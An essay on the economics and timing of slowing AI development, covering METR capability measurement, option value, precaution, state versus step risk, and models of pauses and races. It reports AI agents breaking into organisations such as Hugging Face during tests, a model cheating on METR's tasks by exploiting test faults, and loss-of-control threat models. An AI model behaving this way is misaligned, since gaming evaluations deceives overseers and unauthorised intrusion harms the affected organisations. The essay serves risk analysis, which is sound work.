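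Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at least three months after the earliest one. That interval includes the time Anthropic took to discover the breaches and the time it took to announce them, so it is an upper limit on the delay in detection. OpenAI had another incident in June, involving a portal for Medicare, the American government's health insurance mainly for older people. These cases cannot provide a typical delay, because undiscovered incidents have no discovery date. The average delay for all incidents must be longer than the average for those already found.

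Governments may take longer to react than companies. Stuart Russell, whom Gardels quotes, says the head of one AI company told him that governments would not intervene until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. This is one unnamed executive's opinion. OpenAI, by contrast, paused some of its training because of the summer's incidents, which were far smaller than Chernobyl.

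### When the tests become too easy

The response can also come late because the available tests are too easy to measure the newest systems reliably. To estimate an AI agent's time horizon, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the agent. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

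The measurement quickly becomes too imprecise to be useful. Suppose a model completes 28 of 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be between 75 and 97 percent. If its hazard rate is constant, the lower figure implies a 50 percent horizon of 19 hours and the higher one a horizon of about 180 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more in this range. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on those of older ones.

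Cheating also complicated the measurements. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules instead of solving the tasks as intended. The estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures. More capable models may be better at finding such faults, which could make the measurements less reliable when they matter most.

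METR published an update on 20 November, a little over six months after the notice. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months, it would have tripled in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the new collection of tasks includes some that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

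The update also includes tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

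The old tasks may also have made AI look more capable than it is. METR points out that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results a computer can check. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He adds that at an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. These comparisons are a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job that AI can take over from a person. They are weaker evidence that AI is less dangerous, because breaking into a computer system is a task with a clear result,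 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face succeeded at it.

Measurements may stay poor for work without a clear result, such as choosing which research to pursue. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to check. If AI systems became able to direct their own research, developers might therefore first notice it from the speed of their own progress. Anthropic admits that it has not always recognised the speed of its own progress at once.

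## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

People can still repair an error they notice late if the damage is reversible, so the case for slowing down is strongest when the damage is irreversible. Such damage takes several forms.

Extinction is the most final kind of harm, and human extinction would leave nobody to try to reverse it. The last passenger pigeon died in an American zoo in 1914, only a few decades after the species had numbered in the billions, and nobody has been able to bring it back.

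A lasting loss of control would leave people alive but unable to change course. Past tyrannies have ended partly because dictators die and their soldiers can desert. An AI system that had taken control would not age and might not need soldiers, so its rule might not end in these ways. But nobody has seen such a state, so any estimate of how long it would last is a guess.

In other cases, people release something they cannot take back. In 1935, Australia released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles in its sugar cane. The toads largely ignored the beetles, and by a common estimate Australia now has about 200 million toads. Nobody can recall a published AI model either. In 2023, someone leaked the files of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and copies spread within days. However, an irreversible release does not always cause irreversible harm.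 Unlike toads, a downloaded model does not multiply by itself, and it normally does nothing until someone runs it. It also becomes outdated, which gives people time to prepare defences against what it can do.

Much other damage can be reversed if people spend enough money. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests asking what it would cost to reverse a change, since with enough spending even a lost forest can grow back. Habits can be as hard to reverse as physical damage. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

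Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it hardly matters. Permanence makes a loss worse only if the loss is already serious. He also distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which economists can price, from the loss of something unique, such as a species of tiger, which many people refuse to measure on the same scale as money. Economic calculations are better suited to the first kind of loss.

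### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers. If the authorities preserve it, they can still sell the timber later, but if loggers cut it down, the decision is final. Arrow and Fisher concluded that authorities who do not yet know what the forest is worth should subtract something from the expected benefits of logging, because logging removes the option of preserving it. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. *Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The OECD uses the more exact term *quasi-option value* for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

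Suppose a technology brings a gain of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10 percent. Building it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8 on average, so people who had to decide today would build it. If they wait a year and learn the answer, they will build it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 18 next year is worth 17.1 today, more than twice the value of building now. But if they learn nothing during the year, they face the same gamble a year later, which is worth only 7.6 today. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of learning the answer is above about 4 percent.

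This figure is low because the possible loss is so large. If people could undo most of the harm, they would need a much better chance of learning something:

| Loss if the technology is dangerous | Value of building now | Chance of learning needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.2 | Waiting never pays |
| 10 | 17 | 85% |
| 30 | 15 | 25% |
| 100 | 8 | 4% |

Waiting has value only if people could learn something that would change their decision. With a possible loss of 100, building the technology is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below one in six, or about 17 percent. A year of research that could raise the estimate from 10 percent to at most 15 percent would have no value here, because people would build the technology anyway.

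Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is plausible for a forest, which researchers can study while it stands, but less so for a technology whose faults appear only in use. Suppose people can learn whether a technology is safe only by building it, and a trial at 5 percent of full scale would show this within a year. If the harm is proportional to the scale, the trial gains 1 or loses 5. Running the trial, and then building the rest if the technology is safe, is worth 16.7, compared with 7.6 for waiting and learning nothing.

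The trial is a bad idea if even a small version can cause the full loss of 100, as an organism might if it escaped from a test field. The plan is then worth only 7.2, less than building everything at once. People would learn the answer too late to avoid the loss and would have delayed most of the benefits.

### When one loss ends the game

Averages can also mislead when people take the same risk many times. The risk compounds, as it does in a long task that a single error can ruin, so a 1 percent risk of total loss taken 100 times leaves only about a 37 percent chance of survival. Suppose gamblers stake everything they have in each round, with a 99 percent chance of gaining 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. Their money grows by almost 4 percent per round on average. After 100 rounds, the average fortune is about 48 times the original stake, but about 63 percent of the gamblers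 have nothing. After 500 rounds, the average is more than 250 million times the stake, but fewer than one in 100 gamblers has any money left.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) draw a strict rule from this arithmetic. They define *ruin* as a loss from which recovery is impossible. If people suspect that an action could ruin humanity or all life on Earth, those who propose it must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb, Read and colleagues treat the harm as infinite because it lasts forever, so no benefit can make up for the risk. They argue that a past without ruin proves little, since evidence of ruin would come too late. They also hold that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution, because an unexpectedly good outcome cannot compensate for ruin.

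They apply the rule only to irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but they consider its effects mostly local and well studied, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is enough for a limited number of reactors. In their view, genetically modified crops fall under the rule because they can breed with wild plants, and nobody could then separate the two. By the same test, an AI program that reads X-rays in one hospital would need only the ordinary comparison, but a program that could copy itself across the internet would fall under the rule.

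Taleb and colleagues say that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, which is true if the risk does not fall. But if the first attempt carries a 1 percent risk and people learn enough from each attempt to halve the risk of the next, their chance of surviving any number of attempts is about 98 percent. The effect of a delay also depends on whether the risk comes with each year that passes (state risk) or with each new advance (step risk), since a delay adds years but not advances.

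Treating the harm as infinite causes a different problem. The expected loss is then infinite whether the chance of harm is one in ten or one in a billion, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer course. A very large but finite loss avoids this and still justifies great caution. If the loss in the earlier example were a million instead of 100, building would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were below about one in 50,000.

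The case against genetically modified crops is also incomplete. Taleb and colleagues give good reasons to think that nobody could recall a gene once it had spread among wild plants, but they do not show how its spread would ruin the world. In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier for human health than conventional ones. This finding cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, but it suggests that the rule can forbid something useful merely because it spreads.

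### Losses from waiting

Sunstein is sympathetic to precaution but objects that every option in a decision can cause irreversible losses. Efforts to burn less coal may lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which can also cause irreversible harm. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if the cuts prove unnecessary. The OECD makes a similar point about equipment such as fishing fleets, which owners cannot easily convert to another use.

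Waiting can also cause irreversible harm by delaying benefits. Researchers developed golden rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A, to help prevent a deficiency that can blind or kill children. How much it would help is disputed, but a child who goes blind while a government waits for more evidence will not recover if the rice turns out to be safe. Similarly, if AI helps researchers find a treatment for a fatal disease, it will come too late for patients who have already died.

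The calculation can include such losses. Suppose a year's delay also means permanently losing benefits worth 3. In the example with a possible loss of 100, waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of learning the answer is above about 36 percent, compared with 4 percent before. If the lost benefits are worth 10, waiting is not worthwhile even if people are certain to learn the answer.

Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is not always doing nothing. In climate policy, waiting for more research allows greenhouse gases to build up, and some of them stay in the air for centuries. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who described early cuts in emissions as buying an option to slow the warming more cheaply later. After weighing the losses on both sides, Sunstein concludes that the danger from climate change is great enough to justify spending money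 that can't be recovered.

### Learning from disasters that do not happen

Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to a technology that, like AI, could spread through the whole economy. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

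As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. Suppose they first put the chance of a disaster at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, and the damage would be at least as large as the output, the sector should switch when

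N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's yearly outputs with the new and the old technology, and they grow at rates G and g. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Together they give the yearly risk of becoming trapped. The brackets contain what a trapped sector loses permanently, which is the old output plus the amount by which the yearly damage, δN, exceeds the new output. The discount rate, ρ, gives later years less weight.

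In their main example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and half of the sectors that have switched would be trapped. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, the formula gives the following timetable:

| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
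| 2.6 percent a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8 percent a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

A faster-growing technology is worth using earlier in the safest sectors but should reach the most dangerous ones later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong, so faster growth also makes the potential damage grow faster. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

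This effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8 percent a year is valued at 500 times its current yearly amount, compared with 71 times for one that grows by 2.6 percent. At 5 percent, the formula gives year 32 for full adoption of the faster technology and year 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. The result also requires the damage to be larger than the output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption, although some delay can still be worthwhile.

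Companies left to themselves would switch too early, because they pay for only part of the damage. Suppose a company bears only the square root of it, so that damage of four times its output costs it twice its output. The formula then gives full adoption after about 31 and 40 years, instead of 43 and 59. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that others would bear could correct this. A single tax for all sectors might not, because it cannot change the order in which they switch. For example, social media companies might adopt a tool early because disinformation is profitable, even if the tool does more harm there than in other sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until people have learned more.

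Like Arrow and Fisher, they assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. If faults appear only in use, slow adoption also slows learning, and some early experiments may be worth their risk. The new technology in the model also keeps improving even if nobody uses it. The model therefore supports slower adoption but not slower research, and slower adoption would not prevent a disaster that begins in the developer's own laboratory.

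### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning by waiting with learning by doing and allow the two to interact. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, as with CFCs. In their model, a company scales up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and a regulator represents society. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, but it has more to gain from success than society has, or less to lose from failure.

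Suppose again that society gains 20 or loses 100, but the company bears only half of the loss. Society should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 17 percent, but the company wants to go ahead if it is below 29 percent. Between these two figures, the company can honestly believe that it should continue when society would want it to stop. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this "weak optimism". It can last a long time if the possible harm is sudden and extreme, because each month without harm makes the company just confident enough to continue. They show that under some taxes on research, the resulting loss to society has no upper limit, a problem that a firm cap prevents.

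In the 2026 model, the regulator caps how fast the company can scale up the technology at the pace she would choose if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She revises the cap as evidence arrives. She charges the company nothing for staying within the cap and forbids it to go faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company knows and however little of the harm it bears. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan achieves. The speed limit never does worse than the plan. A company that goes more slowly than the limit allows must have a reason, and because the company is more willing than society to take the risk, the regulator would find that reason even more persuasive. In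 the example, society wants to stop when the chance of danger is 17 percent, so it is better off when a company that privately puts the chance at 30 percent stops by itself.

Their other main result concerns whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if she never has a reason to replace the rest of it, whatever has happened so far. She might promise the company a bonus for scaling up all the way to the limit. This would not reduce the worst-case guarantee, but once the company had begun, she would do better to cancel the bonus, because the company would then be more willing to stop if it discovered a danger. The company could foresee this and would not trust the promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee.

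This is a practical advantage, because a company that distrusts a promised bonus might also distrust a promised ban. But the guarantee may be worth little, because it is only as good as the regulator's plan. If she knows almost nothing, she may set the limit far too high or too low. The proofs also do not imply that the limit should be strict. In the example with a 10 percent chance of danger, a regulator who expected to learn nothing by waiting would let the company build at once.

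Waiting also helps if people use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if safety research or new laws can make a harmful technology beneficial over time, and if this change is less likely at a larger scale. The regulator would then plan a slower path, because each period of waiting might remove some of the danger as well as reveal it.

The assumption that companies are too eager is reasonable for a race between AI developers, but it does not fit every technology. A company may develop a vaccine too slowly because most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, and a speed limit cannot make the company go faster. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

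Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that AI already needs a limit. Writing in June 2026, they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of the damage was repairable, so the break-in does not refute their judgement, but it is the kind of evidence that should lead a regulator to revise her plan.

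She would also have to measure the scale of the technology to limit it. For AI, the obvious measure is what a model can do, but METR's tests of this had become unreliable for the most capable models by May 2026. Computing power is easier to measure, but better software can make a model more capable without any increase in computing power.

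## When slowing down lowers the risk, and when it does not

Delaying a technology by a year gives people more time to learn, but it also exposes them to existing dangers for another year. Whether the delay lowers the total risk depends on how much of that risk comes from the passage of time and how much from technological advances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State risk* grows with the time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because each year they exist adds another chance of accidental war. *Step risk* comes from each advance, however long people wait before making it. An example is the risk some physicists feared before the Trinity test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Delaying the test by a year would not have changed how nitrogen behaves, and only better calculations could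 have improved the decision.

Suppose a technology develops in ten steps, one a year at full speed, with a hazard of 0.01 for each year and 0.02 for each step. The hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). At full speed, H is 0.3 and the probability is 26 percent. At half speed, the steps still contribute 0.2, but the years contribute 0.2 instead of 0.1, so H is 0.4 and the probability rises to 33 percent. Slowing down lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to cut the total hazard by more than a quarter. If they cut it by half, the probability falls to 18 percent.

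Unlike a slowdown, which only postpones the remaining steps, a permanent halt cancels them. The state risk of the present level of technology still continues for as long as the halt lasts.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome faster technological progress. Their simplest model contains only state risk. If the hazard rate δ depends on the level of technology A, the total hazard is

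H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

The integral adds up the hazard at every level, weighted by the time spent there. Faster growth shortens that time, so H falls. If H is infinite, a catastrophe will eventually happen, and a temporary acceleration changes only the date. Stagnation makes a catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. A world set back to 1924 might be safer at first, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

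The effect can be small. In one of their illustrations, jumping ahead by ten years of growth, when the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent. They also ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. If one is bound to happen eventually, stopping at a fairly safe level could still postpone it for a very long time, which would matter to most people now alive.

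With step risk, the answer depends on how the danger responds to speed. Suppose the hazard per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Halving the speed then has the following effect on the total:

| Exponent ζ | Total hazard at half speed, compared with full speed |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times |
| 2 | Half |

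The economist Charles Jones has compared technological development to Russian roulette. Each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous however long the player waits between pulls, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. To argue for slowing down because correction takes time is to claim that the exponent is above 1. Two advances at once would then be more dangerous than the same two in sequence, because people would have less time to notice the effects of each. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI.

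Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a second reason to favour growth. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will give up more for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and later fall. Under the best possible policy, faster growth can lower the total risk even if the exponent is somewhat above 1. This result depends partly on assuming that one safety measure protects against several dangers for the same price. That is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

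Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires all technologies to speed up together, including those that provide safety. In their counterexample, safety improves on its own schedule, so the danger equals the level of technology divided by the square of elapsed time. Humanity then has some chance of lasting if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster. People who think AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research can follow are describing this case. In the abstract of a newer version (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

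### A year of safety research

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to the last stretch of AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At full speed, the leading lab spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. The period lasts 18 months, during which computing power doubles every six months. The monthly hazard is

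(h + k × v) × exp(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the hazard of each unit of progress and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to it halves the hazard. Gan sets the step exponent at 1, so speed alone does not change the total step risk.

The scenario gives full-speed development a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a total hazard of ln 4 (about 1.39). Three quarters of that hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable. Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Moving all computing power into safety research multiplies the lab's effort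 there by 20, but diminishing returns make learning only 2.7 times as fast, so each halving still takes 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, and the lab also has to develop the model.

Gan proposes that the lab stop making its models more capable for a year and do only safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then carry out the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the other seven eighths for safety. Every advance arrives a year later than it otherwise would. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. Even if it is only 69 percent as productive, the chance is 8 percent.

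Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because computing power grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end. Over the first two years they lose everything, since the lab serves nobody until month 30. In the model, the lab's computing power keeps growing even without revenue, though a real company might struggle to buy the chips. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a milder plan with seven and a half months of learning leaves a risk of 8 percent. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but about half of it over the first two.

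The risk is low in the simulation because the hazard stays far below its ceiling until near the end. If the hazard were at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project set the 75 percent, the 18 months and the other main targets by judgement, not measurement. Gan points out that the Samotsvety forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, learning first would lower it to about 0.6 percent. The proportional reduction would be the same, but the risk would fall by 9 percentage points instead of 67, so other considerations could more easily outweigh the benefit.

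The productivity of safety research matters most, and nobody has measured it. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 40 percent if outside assessors capped each company's risk. He treats this policy as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that the pause would have that effect if a month of safety research at the usual level removed 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model assumes that pauses work, so it cannot be evidence that they do. It is more useful for working out when a pause should happen and how much the results depend on the productivity of safety research. At half the assumed productivity, a lab that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would finish 25 months late, and at a quarter, 52 months late.

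If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down increases the risk. Gan calculates that a rule limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would delay the final model by a year and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring researchers to use AI models that are 21 months old would raise the chance by 16.8 points, because this rule slows progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

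Timing matters even if the research works. A month of pause saves roughly

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative shortly before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the period is left to protect. Politically, this is awkward. Governments are most likely to agree to a pause once the danger is obvious, and by then, in this model, a pause may only prolong it. The calculation assumes that the danger ends with the final model. If it continued, knowledge gained late would still have something to protect.

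Starting a pause as early as possible is not always best either. Later models may make safety research more productive, and methods that work on today's models may not work on their successors. If research productivity tripled over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to begin a year's pause would be just after month nine. Waiting until then would lower the chance of catastrophe to only 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once.

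A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service and the lab spends most of the extra safety effort early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance. With this budget, also slowing capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. The better source depends on how much of the computing power freed at the end can serve customers. If most of it can, delay would deprive customers of a lot of service, so the computing power for safety should come from them. If it would sit idle, capability research should contribute too. Gan uses the same model and judgements in both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

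### Computing power that piles up

One objection to pausing is that chips keep accumulating during the pause. When it ends, developers can use them all at once, and progress may be faster than if nobody had paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's paper on pauses agreed between countries, notes that a lab that pauses reaches every later level with more computing power. In his main model, a lab that pauses for a year at the start and then resumes its usual practices finishes only 5.2 months late. This is a serious problem if the pause was meant to leave more time to correct mistakes during the dangerous final months.

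This catching up can lower the risk in Gan's model. Even if nobody learns anything during the year, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab waits while its AI model is fairly safe and then spends less time with the dangerous models. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit also depends on the step exponent being 1. If the exponent is 2, passing through the same levels at twice the speed doubles the step risk. People who want to slow AI because they think speed itself is dangerous therefore have the most reason to worry about how a pause ends.

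They can answer that a regulator should also limit the pace after the pause. The replay plan does this by cutting the share of computing power for capability research from a half to an eighth. This limit is harder to enforce than a complete stop, because inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, and some work is both. The regulator could limit the supply of chips instead, but that would also leave less computing power for safety research and customers.

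### A less careful rival

A slowdown by one developer may let another take the lead. Gan represents this danger as a fixed deadline of 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leader halted. The model does not include the rival itself, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival speeds up when the leader slows down, copies the leader's safety research or agrees to slow down too. Gan's separate paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats the pace as the outcome of a race between labs.

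Whether the objection holds depends on how likely the leader is to lose its lead and how dangerous the rival is. Suppose the leader has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed and a 15 percent chance after a pause, while a rival that took the lead would have a 60 percent chance. The pause lowers the total risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader at full speed, the pause lowers the risk even if losing the lead is quite likely. The objection therefore depends on AI being dangerous, and usually on the rival's AI being more so. It also depends on one developer's restraint not slowing the technology as a whole.

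How long a careful leader can slow down depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. That is shorter than the year in Gan's scenario, where a rival also needs time to build what it cannot copy. A leader could use some of that time without being overtaken, but only once, and racing to enlarge the lead first would bring the dangerous models sooner. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none of them would have to give up its lead.

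### Lives lost while waiting

Delay also harms people whom AI would otherwise have saved. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers delay from the standpoint of people alive today. According to Gan, Bostrom's model has several phases, and a later pause can be more valuable than an earlier one because stronger AI systems can make safety research more productive. Bostrom also writes that a pause can backfire in several ways, including by letting computing power accumulate.

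The trade-off is easy to calculate under assumptions that favour speed. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose a successful superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and only people alive today count. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about 4.7 points.

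In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start easily passes both tests. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive as he assumes, the same pause would lower a 10 percent risk by about 1.7 percentage points. That should be enough for the average person to want the pause but not for the person in poor health, even though they agree on every fact. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent all those future lives.

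Other dangers continue while AI is delayed. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of deploying a superintelligent system against the other risks people face until it is deployed. Binder gives the example of biological research that could temporarily increase the danger from disease but permanently reduce it. If AI would remove other extinction risks of 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This weakens the case for delay only if AI would remove those other risks, and an AI that made biological weapons easier to build would add to them.

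### Failures that come later and are worse

In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI threatens humanity and argue that safety measures may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so a bystander should refuse. They claim that AI is similar if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. They suggest defining a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

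Good enough safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. Suppose an early failure would do 4 units of damage and a late one 100. Safety measures that replace the early failure with a possible late one are then worthwhile only if they leave less than a 4 percent chance of the late one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can achieve this, because safety depends on fallible people and institutions and requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great harm without it. If AI becomes equally good at protecting and harming people, chance fluctuations will sometimes make the harm greater than the protection.

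These are reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they do not make failure certain. The comparison with climbing also fails after the fall. A climber who falls is back on the ground, whereas developers who cause an accident still have their models and knowledge and can resume from where they were. An early accident therefore prevents a later, worse one only if it leads people to stop or become more careful. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether people might learn from failures, and reply that their reasoning applies to every new climb. But if people learn nothing from the early accident, refusing the chalk only adds a smaller disaster to the larger one.

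The argument does not count against every kind of slowdown. A reply to *AI Safety* on the discussion site LessWrong objects that the example does not fit a halt, which is the main measure people like Yudkowsky propose. A halt keeps the climber at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Their argument is more of a problem for Gan's plan, in which a year of safety research prepares the way for much more powerful AI models. Gan avoids the problem in his model by treating a loss of control as equally final at every level, so postponing it cannot make it worse.

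### Slow spread and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether events will move too fast to correct. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as *AI as Normal Technology* predicts, people will see most of its harms while those harms are still small. In Gan's terms, a system that few organisations rely on has a low state hazard, and resilience lowers that hazard further without slowing anyone down. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limiting advanced AI to a few companies would make society less resilient, because a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone at once.

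Slow adoption does much less to reduce step risk, which arises when a developer trains and tests a new model. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began during an internal test.

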